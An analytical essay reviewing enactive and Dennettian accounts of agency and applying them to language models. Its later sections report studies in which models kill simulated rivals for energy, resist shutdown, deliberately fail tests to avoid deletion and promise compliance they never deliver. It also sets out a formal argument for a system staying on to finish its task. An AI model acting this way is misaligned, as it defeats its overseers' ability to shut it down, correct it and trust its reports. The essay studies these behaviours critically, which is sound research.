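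These verdicts are not fully independent. ChatGPT is marked down on asymmetry partly because it has no norms of its own to guide its interactions, but the normativity condition already covers that. Without that reason, the main remaining objection on asymmetry is that somebody has to write a prompt first.

### An automaton that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a language automaton rather than an agent. An automaton can carry out a long sequence of operations without help, whereas an autonomous system also defines its own identity and norms. They use "task" for anything a machine can do as an operation and a person can do as an action, such as summarising a report.

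The automaton's output is "purpose-structured" because it inherits the structure that people's purposes gave the training text. A model that has learned to write cake recipes will list steps in an order that leads to a cake, without wanting a cake. The output is also "purpose-bound", because later training keeps it within the range that people find sensible. When a model writes a plan and then follows it, the borrowed structure shapes what it does next. The training text explains where the plan came from, but that doesn't make the plan less effective. A model with access to someone's email could get a refund with a borrowed plan just as well as with an original one.

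*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) argues that people who talk to a chatbot tend to supply the missing partner themselves. In enactive theory, a conversation involves at least two autonomous participants, and the exchange can change what each of them is able to do. With a chatbot, only the person has anything at stake. The paper calls the result "susceptive sense-making", in which the person takes up and carries all of the meaning. It suggests that the more smoothly the chatbot converses, the more of this work is left to the person. A friend gets tired of hearing about the same problem repeatedly, or offers another way to see it, but a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely.

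Some of their evidence comes from the chat logs of early ChatGPT users. People who began by announcing that files would follow, or that "this is not a task", often got a long and useless answer before they had finished explaining what they wanted. Users called this "rushing" and learned to write prompts that prevented it. In another comparison, ChatGPT 3.5 did not clarify, acknowledge or follow up as expert human listeners did. These are old systems, and a chatbot that waited and asked questions would spare its users this work without becoming any more autonomous. We therefore learn more from this evidence about the users than about whether the machine is an agent. It is also a reason to distrust the feeling of talking to someone as a sign of agency.

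Barandiaran and Almendros reject a common argument that such a system is harmless. The argument holds that language models are only statistical processors and that most of the risk comes from people who believe the hype, so the risk will fade once everyone sees through it. They object that this ignores what the systems can do. A table of word statistics could not do the same job, since no body of text would be large enough to fill it in. Neurons can also be described as probabilistic devices, so the description settles little about the abilities of anything built from them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has called these systems agency without intelligence, but Barandiaran and Almendros call them collective intelligence without agency.

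They also worry about who will own the automata. Agents that work well use a great deal of computing power, so wealthy owners could have capable assistants while everyone else has cheap ones. Powerful people have so far needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. An automaton that does the same work removes this check because it has no purposes of its own.

### What newer systems change

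Many systems now save notes and read them in later sessions, and a model trained to reason at length can write the secret number into working text that the user doesn't see. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that this is still text outside the weights, like Leonard's photographs. But the model's activity this week determines part of what it will read next week, and two copies of the same model with different notes will behave differently. Each copy has a history that its own activity produced, which resembles Barandiaran and Rama's web of habits, except that a file doesn't fade from disuse as a habit does. The notes add to interactional asymmetry, but they don't make the system precarious.

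Unattended runs have changed more. Barandiaran and Almendros argued that mistakes pile up when no person is there to catch them. A recipe can be 98% correct and still put eggshells in the mixture and the cake in the fridge. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and that nothing ever gets corrected. The chance of completing 50 steps is then

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

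They cited tests on which language models scored far below humans, and thought it too early to judge whether the systems could even operate "as if" they were agents. It is no longer too early, because leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which they could not do if their errors simply accumulated.

During such a run, most of what the model reads results from its own actions. The definition of interactional asymmetry only requires a system to change the conditions of its coupling for some time. A model that installs a program, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the program does this for hours. "Partly met" now seems too low a rating, unless the lack of self-generated norms is to count against the system twice. Cuffari and colleagues, who considered tool-using agents, still observe that exchanges with language models do not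 happen unless a person prompts them. This is true of conversation but less true of a model that a timer starts every night, although a person set the timer.

Reinforcement learning meets only part of the normativity condition. In this training, a system tries out actions, and an algorithm makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) distinguishes whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard for success comes from the system or from someone else. A system that learns from labelled examples neither evaluates itself nor sets the standard, because it is only compared with answers that people provided. A thermostat-like controller can register at each moment how far it is from its target. A reinforcement learning system can also assess an action by everything that followed from it, including effects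 that arrive much later. Rafiee and Sutton think this captures an important part of normativity. However, a person still writes the reward function, so the standard for success comes from outside the system.

Some researchers have tried to reduce that dependence by rewarding a system for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, or by letting it construct new goals from its experience. Rafiee and Sutton regard these methods as progress but think that none gives a system norms that arise from its own organization.

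The behavioural sign that Barandiaran and Almendros offered has become less reliable. As they note, developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models, and these models often go back and fix a step without being asked. The argument from the loss function still holds, since the models learned to check their work only because training rewarded correct answers.

Butlin (2022) uses a different test in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained on labelled examples are not. Both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for, so it produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. The change in how developers train language models therefore matters a great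 deal on Butlin's test, but makes almost no difference on the enactive test, because that test depends on whose standard the system meets.

Other facts could change only with a different kind of machine. If a language model failed at every task, its weights would remain on the disk, and people would still have to supply the chips and electricity. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger bases agency on the fact that organisms manufacture themselves and algorithms do not. He concludes that algorithms will always be tools of real agents.

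Villalobos and Dewhurst are less sure that computers are excluded in principle. In 2017 they argued that a physically built Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can meet classical enactive theory's requirements for autonomy. What the machine writes affects what it later reads, much as a language model's output becomes its input. They suggest that someone could also design a precarious version. An ordinary Turing machine is not precarious, so it would not satisfy the stricter definition that Barandiaran and Almendros use.

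The claim that a model is not the product of its own activity is also becoming less clear, because models now help to make models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a large model to write about 800,000 worked solutions and trained smaller models on them. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the revisions. People still decide when models are used this way and what to keep.

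### Whether a goal needs a self-producing owner

A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do rather than by what has them, can accept these facts about upkeep and reply that they are irrelevant. If two systems receive the same information, weigh the same options and choose the same actions, knowing that one of them also repairs its own membrane would not help anyone predict which outcome either will pursue. People on dialysis depend on machines and hospital staff to stay alive, and they have goals like everyone else. People on hunger strike put a goal ahead of their own survival.

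Enactive theorists can handle these cases because they don't tie every norm to metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person who identifies as a philosopher and struggles to write a good paper about GPT. The goal belongs to a network of interests and plans, and pursuing it helps to preserve that identity. Similarly, someone on hunger strike may be protecting an identity at the expense of their body. But the more enactive theorists rely on patterns of activity to explain norms, the harder it is for them to say why a machine could never have the right pattern. Barandiaran and Almendros accept this, and think that genuine digital agency may still be open to discovery.

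Their main answer is that a goal has to matter to whatever has it. If nothing is at stake for a system, it succeeds only by an observer's standard. A chess program, for example, is no worse off when it loses a game. The functionalist can agree and still say that who benefits from an outcome is a separate question from whether the system will bring it about. Jaeger concedes much of this, accepting that algorithms can have purposes, choose among tasks or objectives without direct human intervention, and use models of the physical world. Jaeger still denies that they are agents, but what they lack doesn't prevent them from pursuing goals competently.

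A more testable answer is that systems without a life of their own will be less competent. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to treating language models as agents when they are only models. Rafiee and Sutton borrow their example of a system that has observed enough traffic lights to predict green, then yellow, then red. It cannot learn from this how to change the sequence, or what to do if the light breaks. An enactive system could intervene and find out what was wrong.

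Current evidence supports only part of the enactive account. A model debugs a program better when it can change the code, run it and try again based on the result than when it can only predict the output from the code. This fits the enactive emphasis on learning about the world by acting in it. But the model does not produce or maintain itself, so self-production does not seem necessary for this skill.

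Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether a machine could complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency. If they are right about language models, machines now can. They also suggest that the lack of autonomy may be a safety feature, since an assistant that could create its own norms might revolt. A system without such norms would not revolt in that sense, but it could still do harm while pursuing someone else's goal.

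### Turning the conditions into measurements

The enactive verdicts so far rest on argument. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to say what one would look for in a system's dynamics. Some systems compress their fine detail into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain the detail. In a bacterium, for example, the level of one signalling protein sums up a great deal of chemistry and controls how the flagella turn. Write $Z_t$ for the variables that the system generates for itself at time $t$, and $F_S$ for the rule by which they point to a later state:

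$$Z^{\text{ant}}_{t'} = F_S(Z_t)$$

The internal gap is the difference between this anticipated state and the actual state $Z_{t'}$, and the system can use this gap to correct itself. An observer chooses other variables and builds a model $F_O$ of the system's behaviour. The external gap is the difference between $F_S$ and $F_O$.

Their main example is *E. coli*. A rise in temperature usually means that oxygen is about to run out, and the bacterium responds to warming by turning down its genes for respiration. When experimenters reversed the relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker link between warming and this response. An observer whose model was fixed in advance would not have predicted the change.

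Horibe and Suzuki then classify seven kinds of system. The bacterium passes all three tests. The Watt governor fails because its arms constrain the valve without compressing any information. A language model passes the tests for compression and constraint, because it compresses text into internal variables that constrain its next output. It fails the third test, the gap, because training fitted its dynamics to data and objectives that came from outside.

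The third test is the weak point. The maze network that heads for red objects also came from training on an external objective, and it departs from its designers' model when the doors are painted blue. Horibe and Suzuki guard against such cases by saying that the external gap is a difference in how the dynamics came about, not an error in prediction. But then measuring the gap can't determine whether a system passes, and one has to look up the system's history. The bacterium's history is not so different from a network's. Evolution rewired the bacteria over many generations, under conditions that experimenters had set, and retraining a network on reversed data would rewire it too. Horibe and Suzuki name several existing measures that could help but compute none of them. One is effective information, which indicates whether the large-scale variables have a more coherent causal organization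 than the fine detail.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose six metrics, most of them with formulas. They would call a system an agent only if it showed semantic closure, measurement–control complementarity and anticipatory modulation together. The semantic closure index is

$$SCI = \frac{\sum_i W(i)\,\chi_{\text{int}}(i)\,\chi_{\text{fun}}(i)}{\sum_i W(i)}$$

Each $i$ is an "interpreter", a structure that links a signal to a consequence, such as a receptor through which sugar changes how a cell swims. $W(i)$ is its importance to the system's survival. $\chi_{\text{int}}$ is 1 if the system's own processes maintain the interpreter, $\chi_{\text{fun}}$ is 1 if disturbing it breaks the link, and each is otherwise 0. For a language model, researchers would have to identify the parts of the network that turn inputs into actions, disable each one, and find out what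 maintains it. The last step needs no experiment, because in ordinary use hardware and company staff maintain all the weights. Every $\chi_{\text{int}}$ is therefore 0, and so is the index, which matches the verdict on individuality.

Measurement–control complementarity is the extent to which sensing predicts later action and action predicts later sensing:

$$MCC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[I(S_t : A_{t+\Delta}\,|\,M_t, V_t) + I(A_t : S_{t+\Delta}\,|\,M_t, V_t)\right]$$

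$S$ is what the system senses, $A$ is what it does, $M$ is its internal state, $V$ is its viability (how well it is managing to stay in existence), and $\Delta$ is a delay. The data would be a log of everything the model read and every action it took, with its activations at each step. A transformer's full set of activations already contains the current input, so the input adds no information once $M_t$ is known, and the first term is zero. Researchers would have to choose a summary of the activations, and the result would depend on their choice. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that an ordinary engineered controller could score high.

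López-Díaz and Gershenson measure anticipatory modulation with two numbers. The first is how much a system's internal variables improve predictions of its future viability beyond those based on its surroundings and immediate reactions. The second is how much its behaviour suffers when an experimenter disrupts those variables, compared with a control disruption that does as much general damage. They require both because a variable could predict the future without affecting anything, and ordinary feedback could affect behaviour without involving anticipation. This metric is the closest to being usable on a network today, since researchers can already train a probe to read a chosen fact from activations, disrupt the activations it reads, and disrupt others for comparison.

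The remaining three metrics would need records over longer periods. The affordance reconstruction rate counts how often a system gains a new and repeatable link between sensing and acting that it maintains itself and that widens what it can viably do. A model with fixed weights could gain such a link only through what it saves, such as a program it wrote for its own later use. Syntactic open-endedness tests whether a system's novelty keeps exceeding what any fixed, finite description could generate, and this test would need a very long record of behaviour. Viability-corrected skill acquisition divides an improvement in performance by the data, energy, development and time it required. Training records would supply most of the figures for those resources.

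None of these works reports a value computed for a trained model. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their programme preliminary and give expected rather than measured results for self-reproducing chemical vesicles, slime moulds, robots built from living cells, multicellular collectives and nervous systems. Rafiee and Sutton state that they do not turn their concepts into tests.

Most of the metrics also depend on $V$, and it isn't clear what viability would be for a network. One could substitute success at a task, but the metrics would then measure how well a system pursues an assigned goal, the kind of goal the enactive conditions were designed to exclude. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine should mean keeping its battery charged, preserving its hardware or retaining the skills it has learned.

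## Language models in a simulation where they can run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models a simple form of viability by placing them in simulated bodies that can starve. They based the simulation on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which agents follow simple fixed rules to gather a resource on a grid. In their version, a language model chooses each agent's actions.

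The grid is 30 by 30 squares. Moving one square uses 2 units of an agent's energy, staying still uses 1, and producing offspring uses 150. Stepping onto an energy source adds 50. An agent dies when its energy runs out, and the program removes it from the grid. An agent perceives a 5-by-5 area around itself and can send messages over a slightly larger one. It can also give energy to a nearby agent, or kill one and take its energy. At every step, the model receives a description of the agent's surroundings, its energy and its notes from the last three steps. It then outputs a summary, its "thoughts and feelings", and an action.

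The prompt never gives survival as a goal, but its wording isn't neutral. It uses the word "die" for an agent that runs out of energy, includes the option to "attack and kill", and lists the agent's parent and descendants. In one experiment, agents run by GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially over 200 steps without being told to reproduce, but the prompt included reproduction as an option every time.

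### Starvation and poison

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources anywhere. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could at most double that. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of their trials, and the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials.

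Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. (Their discussion has the Flash result backwards, with the attacks disappearing under the original prompt.)

A separate test pitted survival against a task. The prompt instructed an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time, and GPT-4o-mini complied half the time. When the agent had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, compliance fell to 33.3% in four models and stayed at 100% in three.

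| Model | Attacks, original prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Complied despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 6 | 0 | 5 of 6 |

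Masumori and Ikegami report percentages without the number of trials, but one can work out that there were six. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages also fit six trials. If an agent shares energy $x$ times in one trial out of $n$ and never in the others, the mean is $x/n$ and the standard deviation is $x/\sqrt{n}$, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is $\sqrt{n}$. For Claude Sonnet 4, the standard deviation is 0.816 and the mean is 0.333, which gives a ratio of 2.45, the square root of 6.

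There were six trials for each model in each condition, and GPT-4o's large drop was from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap at least that wide would still occur about 8% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's compliance fell from three trials to two, which is too small a change to be evidence of an effect.

The tables also don't support the abstract's claim of attack rates above 80% "in the strongest models". Only GPT-4o passed 80%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Masumori and Ikegami count among the larger models, never attacked and always headed for the treasure. There is little evidence for their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. All eight models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

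### Whether a survival goal predicts the behaviour

On Dennett's account, a model wants to survive if attributing that desire to it predicts what it will do across many situations. GPT-4o comes closest, because it killed for energy and mostly refused the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but went into the poison every time someone told it to. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused the poison but gave away energy it needed to stay alive. The description "it wants to survive" would need a list of exceptions for each model, and by the test in *Real Patterns*, a description with that many exceptions captures very little.

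Even GPT-4o's refusals have another explanation. An agent that expects to die soon after touching poison may also expect to die before it reaches the treasure, in which case turning back would not reduce its chance of completing the task.

GPT-4o could still have a survival goal even though one sentence removed most of its attacks. The sentence may have changed what the model took death to mean, just as a person who would fight over food in a famine may happily lose at a board game. But an interpreter who gives this explanation has to know in advance how the model will interpret each description of its situation, and can't work that out from the goal alone. The goal also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in only three of six trials with the same starting position and prompt.

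Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' training text, in which people constantly reason about staying alive. A more deflationary reading is that the model continues a familiar kind of story. Two starving strangers with one weapon is a well-known scene, and adding a sentence about a game changes the genre. But almost no result would count against this reading. It explains sharing as easily as killing, since stories about people who divide their last food are just as common. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers a more testable explanation. It connects risky behaviour under threat to a "persona vector", a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a self-preserving character, and proposes using this direction to detect and reduce the behaviour.

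Later simulations make it look unlikely that all language models have a survival instinct. *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on an experiment by the company Emergence AI in which agents had to earn energy to stay alive. Ten agents run by ChatGPT-5 Mini committed only two crimes, but they neglected what they needed to do to survive and all died within seven days, whereas every agent survived in the world run with Claude.

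Most models treat their own removal differently from the removal of others. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a lake voted on rules that would expel one of them. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own bill 85% of the time when the bill named another agent and 3% of the time when it named Qwen itself. But across the models, agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when resources were plentiful and 34% of the time when scarcity was fatal. Votes also shifted when the prompt told agents what to want.

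### Whether anything is at stake

When an agent dies in the simulation, nothing happens to the language model behind it. The same weights continue to generate actions for other agents, and the experimenters could start a new agent immediately. If the individual is the network, then like ChatGPT it has nothing to lose.

One could count the simulated agent, with its position, energy and short memory, as the individual, and it does come to an end. It dies because a rule in the program removes it when its energy reaches zero. If the experimenters deleted that rule, the agent could carry on at minus 50 exactly as before. Energy therefore doesn't sustain the agent the way sugar keeps a cell's reactions going. The energy counter does not power the network's calculations, and those calculations do not build or repair anything the agent is made of.

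Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, brought computation and survival closer together by charging agents for every token they generate:

$$C = k\,T\,S^{\alpha}$$

$C$ is the energy used by a call to the model, $T$ is the number of tokens, $S$ is the model's size, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a model of size 9 uses one and a half times as much energy per token as a model of size 4. Because each token uses energy, an agent can shut down if it thinks for too long. Hansen and colleagues use "survival" only as an analogy, and a donation from another agent can revive a deactivated one. Their prompt makes staying active a goal, but agents instructed to maximise the group's total energy sometimes gave away so much that they shut themselves down.

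In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the budget was real money. Six agents with internet access ran for about twelve weeks. Each call to a language model reduced the budget, and running out counted as death. None earned enough to outlast the starting balance of $600, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any agent earned was $5, from a book of its essays. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that solves assigned problems competently is much weaker at finding and solving the problems its own persistence depends on.

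Money that pays for computation is less arbitrary than a counter on a grid. But an agent that made no calls would keep its balance, whereas an organism that did nothing would eventually starve. The researchers removed a clause prohibiting self-preservation from the software's original instructions and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". Self-initiated activity then rose steeply, but they acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate anything emergent from the effect of the new wording. They claim neither organizational closure nor autopoiesis.

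### An agent that cannot be repaired

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) sets a less demanding standard, which Masumori and Ikegami's grid agents meet. It turns three requirements from enactive work on language into conditions that an engineer can check. Embodiment requires a continuing body, possibly simulated, whose state limits what the agent can do and is affected by the results. Linguistic participation requires that the agent and a partner change each other's later behaviour through words or signs. Precariousness requires that the agent regulate the conditions it needs to continue, that these conditions can fail, and that changes in them affect what it does next.

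To test what each condition contributes, Chen and Chen built a "mortal agent", a small learning program that chooses among four actions. It is not a language model, and its words come from fixed text. Its health starts at 350 and can only fall. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, phrased either politely or as a transaction. The agent can refuse silently, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. Answering reduces its health more than refusing does. The partner then either protects the agent from that round's wear or doesn't. Damage grows as health declines.

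The agent learns from experience how likely a partner is to protect it after each action. It scores a spoken action $a$ by the remaining life it can expect:

$$V(a) = \sum_y P(y\,|\,a)\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(h')\,|\,h, a, y\right]$$

Here $y$ is the partner's response, $h$ is current health, $h'$ is health after the encounter, and $R$ is the expected remaining life at a given health if the agent stayed silent and unprotected. The probability also depends on the wording of the request, the partner and the agent's history. Silent refusal gets no response, so its score depends only on the expected damage.

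Agents whose early partners had opposite habits learned opposite ways of asking for protection, and their choices also depended on their health. They survived about 1.5 rounds (5% to 6%) longer when they used what they had learned about particular phrasings and partners than under a policy that ignored those details.

Chen and Chen then continued each life under different rules. In one version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the other, the program restored the agent's health after every encounter. Agents in both versions kept learning how to win protection, but a successful appeal left the agent healthier at the start of the next round only in the first version. The size of this contrast isn't informative, because restoring health guarantees a difference of zero in the second version. The experiment does show that an agent can learn to use language effectively without lasting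 consequences for its body, so fluent and successful appeals aren't evidence that it has anything to lose.

The mortal agent still falls short of the stricter enactive standard. Its designers wrote the formula that makes remaining life valuable, so its norm came from outside. They also saved copies of each adult agent and ran several futures from the same copy, so the same agent could die in more than one of them. Chen and Chen accept that damage and death labels do not by themselves make a system an agent. They describe self-production, and norms that arise from a system's own organization, as a stronger target that they did not attempt.

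### Staying on to finish the job

A system can resist being switched off without any norm of self-preservation. Suppose it values only a finished task, worth $V$. The task gets done with probability $p$ if the system stays on and $q$ if it is shut down. Staying on is then worth

$$(p - q)\,V$$

which is positive whenever the work is less likely to succeed without it. Nothing here requires a metabolism, a boundary or a body that can die. A chess program with access to its own power supply would have the same reason to protect it. A bacterium's self-preservation, on the enactive account, is its own norm and not a means to some further task.

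Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that this reasoning isn't enough to support a prediction, because staying on may help with one goal but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that drops something disgusting when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but perhaps not once its owner objects. A system could likewise want to finish its task except when someone tells it to stop.

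The best-known shutdown experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues, is fairly consistent with this picture. By Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models usually found a way to keep answering. An instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this in two of them, but the third kept resisting in most runs until the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the models they tried, even when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. A strong wish to continue should have shown up in that test, though a weak one might have been present and outweighed by the instruction.

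In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test that can distinguish the two motives. They gave 15 models 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or report its own fault. They defined self-preservation as anything the agent does to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Agents did this in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

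In twelve of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues changed one circumstance at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, it cited its own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, and still cited the task in 12%. When someone or something else could reliably cover the work, which raises $q$ in the formula above, the agent cited the task about half as often and its own fate just as often as before. It would be odd for the two reasons to respond to different changes if they had no connection to how the agent decided.

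They also compared pairs of scenarios that involved the same decision but differed in who would be harmed. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. But a coding agent asked to delete its memory resisted in only 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In a cost-cutting exercise, agents protected an ordinary software tool at least as often as they protected themselves.

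Some of this behaviour therefore concerns the agent's own survival. It isn't a norm in the enactive sense, though, because a model can learn to favour its own survival from human stories or training rewards without producing or maintaining itself. As Zhang and colleagues note, an agent that merely plays a character with a survival instinct can still do real harm once it has tools. Two of the three models whose reasoning they could read described nearly every episode as a test, yet resisted in 29% and 48% of episodes. So knowing that a scenario is fictional is a less reliable safeguard than GPT-4o's response to the game sentence might suggest.

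The agent's motive matters most when choosing a remedy. If the agent is protecting unfinished work, someone who wants to switch it off can arrange a reliable replacement first. If it is protecting itself, a replacement may not help, but restricting it instead of deleting it might. In either case, a promise to comply is not enough, because in 35% of the self-preservation cases the agent promised to take the required step and never did.

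## Inferring a mouse's goal from its behaviour

Zhang and colleagues inferred motives partly from the reasons their agents wrote down, which a mouse cannot provide. A mouse might start in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese to its left or to its right equally often. It sees the cheese and moves one square. If it goes to the cheese ten times out of ten, most people would say that it wants cheese. If it goes eight times out of ten, they would probably still say so, but add that it is a bit clumsy. Three formal tests, all derived from Dennett's intentional stance, turn this kind of judgement into a calculation or an experiment. They use only behaviour, so one can also apply them to a trained network.

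### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the idea that one can describe any physical system in two ways. A "device" description lists how the system responds to each input, while an "agent" description names a goal and leaves the observer to work out what the system would do to reach it. The better description is the one that gave the higher probability to what the system did.

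The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to assume, and so averages over many of each. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the averaged agent description gives to the observed actions, and $M_d$ the probability from the averaged device description. If the observer starts out with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\,|\,\text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

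Orseau and colleagues did not use a mouse, but their formulas work for one. Say that the only possible goals are getting the cheese and avoiding it, and that the mouse makes mistakes at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. If it makes the right move for its goal in $k$ trials out of $n$, the agent description gives its exact sequence of moves a probability of

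$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ trials from $n$. The device description uses the same formula twice, once for the trials with cheese on the left and once for those with cheese on the right, and multiplies the results. It needs both because a device could have one habit for the left and an unrelated one for the right. For ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, the results are:

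| What the mouse does | $M_g$ | $M_d$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |
| Goes to the cheese in four of five trials on each side | 1/495 | 1/900 | 0.65 |
| Always goes left | 1/2772 | 1/36 | 0.01 |

"It wants cheese" does well in the top row because a single goal predicts what the mouse does on both sides, while the device description needs a separate habit fitted for each side. After a hundred trials, the probability of the goal description would be 0.96. The mouse that always goes left has two habits that are just as simple, but no goal on the list explains them.

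For their own experiments, Orseau and colleagues used a triangle in a larger grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description let the triangle react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows more than $10^{14}$ rules. The agent description had four possible goals, one per balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better description. A gap of 7 means odds of about a thousand to one.

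| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Toward one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Some of these results depend on which possibilities the observer included. The agent description scored 30.3 on the path with a change of direction only because it allowed agents to switch goals. Without that allowance it scored 92.1, and the device description would have been favoured. The path along the walls might suggest a goal of avoiding walls, but the list of goals contained only balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept that the results depend on the observer's assumptions and call the probability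 subjective.

They also accept that a system can count as an agent without planning internally. Their example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, whose policy network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. Hubinger and colleagues would call the network an optimizer only if they found a search process inside it.

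The test fails if the cheese is always on the right, because there is then only one habit to learn. Both descriptions give the same probability, and the answer stays at 0.5 after any number of trials. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that if a description of behaviour is already very short, attributing a goal can't shorten it. They add that if a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, a test that looks only at what the rock does could mistake it for something that wants to stop the water.

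### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They propose to test for this by intervening. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if the pipe were wider.

In their version of the example, the mouse can't see the cheese but has learned where it usually is, and the floor is icy. The mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

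$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. Now make the ice so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should learn to choose left. Move the cheese as well, so that $q$ is 0.1, and it should go back to choosing right. A mouse that simply likes the right-hand square would respond to the ice but not to the cheese, and one with a permanently stiff neck would respond to neither.

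To describe such experiments, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The ordinary variables here are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, $p$, and $q$, respectively. Picking the mouse up once and putting it on the left changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to prepare for it. Changing the ice for hundreds of trials changes a mechanism variable, and the experimenters wait for the mouse to learn before recording its new decision rule.

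The discovery algorithm begins by testing pairs of variables. The experimenters hold all variables outside the pair fixed, change one of the two, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. For the cheese-seeking mouse, this produces arrows from $p$ and $q$ to the decision rule. These arrows run from the consequences of a choice back to the choice, the reverse of the usual direction.

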